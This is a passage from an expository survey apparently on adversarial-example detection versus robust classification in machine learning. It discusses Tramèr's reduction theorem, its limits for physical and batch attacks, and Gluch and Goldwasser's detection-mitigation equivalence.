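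Reporting the robust accuracy of the whole system would make such checks easier. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) does this for a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Under the paper's own adaptive attack, an adversarially trained classifier was right 55.9% of the time, and the classifier and detector together succeeded 83.1% of the time. Multiplying their separate error rates, which assumes that they fail independently, would have put the combined figure at 88.1%. The actual figure was lower because the detector tended to miss the images that also fooled the classifier.

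### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that a fast, robust detector would give us a slow robust classifier, but it doesn't rule out such a detector. There may be tasks where slow robust classifiers exist but fast ones don't. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks on which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, and the theorem doesn't imply that detection is hard on those tasks. Tramèr thinks a fast version of his construction is unlikely, at least by the same approach.

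Limits that hold however much computation a classifier uses also apply to detectors. For some tasks, Tsipras and others proved that a classifier can't be both very accurate on natural images and very robust. The theorem extends this trade-off to detectors at twice the perturbation budget. It also extends a known conflict between resisting one type of perturbation and resisting another, which matters for a detector meant to catch every kind of attack.

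The theorem also doesn't apply to attackers who can't find perturbations that would work. The robust risk counts an image as a failure if a successful perturbation exists, even if finding it would take knowledge of the detector or more computation than anyone has. A detector could be useful for years against attackers who don't know about it without implying anything about robust classifiers.

Physical attacks fall outside the theorem for a different reason. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the area it covers, and area doesn't behave like a distance. If you put a small sticker in one corner of a picture and then another in the opposite corner, each step changes only a small patch, but any single patch that covers both changes has to cover nearly the whole picture. The two steps then add up to less than the direct change, which can't happen with a distance, so the proof fails. This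 argument therefore can't show that Perturbation Forgery's near-perfect scores on stickers, glasses and masks imply anything about classifiers.

The theorem also mostly doesn't cover tests on sets of images. It allows any distance, so a whole window of images could be treated as one large image, but a robust detector would then have to flag the window even if only one of its images had a wrong label. USAD flags such windows no more often than clean ones. Its high scores are on windows full of adversarial images, which are easier to detect, so they don't imply a robust classifier.

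*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) extends Tramèr's argument to unfamiliar inputs, claiming that anyone who can detect them robustly, and who has labels for the familiar inputs, can also classify robustly. This matters for methods such as Mahalanobis distance, which researchers use to detect both unfamiliar and adversarial images.

### Detection and mitigation

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with what they call mitigation. In both cases the defender trains a model and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender can only flag the batch or let the model's answers stand, while in mitigation the defender can also replace the answers with better ones. The defender may keep some information secret, so the attacker knows less than a white-box attacker does.

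For classification, a detecting defence provably exists exactly when a mitigating defence does. A detector already counts as a mitigating defence, because a mitigating defender may flag the batch and otherwise return the model's own answers. A defender can also turn a mitigating defence into a detector by running it and flagging the batch if its answers differ too much from the model's.

Suppose the batch has 100 images and the permitted error rate is 1%. On natural images, the model and the mitigating defence will each make at most two mistakes with high probability, so they should disagree on at most four images. The defender flags the batch if they disagree on more than four. If an attack causes eight mistakes by the model and at most three by the mitigating defence, they must disagree on at least five images, so the defender flags the batch.

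Gluch and Goldwasser point out that their result, unlike Tramèr's, preserves running time and needs no limit on the size of the perturbation. But their mitigating defender may still refuse to answer, while Tramèr's classifier must label every image, so their result isn't the fast construction that Tramèr couldn't find. It is still unknown whether a fast robust detector would give us a fast robust classifier that labels every image.

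Their framework suggests why batches might help a defender. An attacker can't send one successful image repeatedly, because the repetition would be easy to notice. They also cite a 2020 defense by Goldwasser and others that handles arbitrary inputs by examining whole batches and declining to classify some of the inputs, but its guarantee covers only sufficiently simple families of classifiers.

The equivalence does not hold for generative tasks, where one input can have many correct outputs. Two models may write different but equally good summaries of an article, so a disagreement between them doesn't mean that either is wrong. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task where attacks can be mitigated but not detected. Its inputs have levels of difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is itself a harder input. The attacker feeds the model's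 answers back into it until it fails, then encrypts the input that caused the failure so that it looks like any other. No efficient detector can detect it, but a defender who has collected a few more training examples can answer it correctly.
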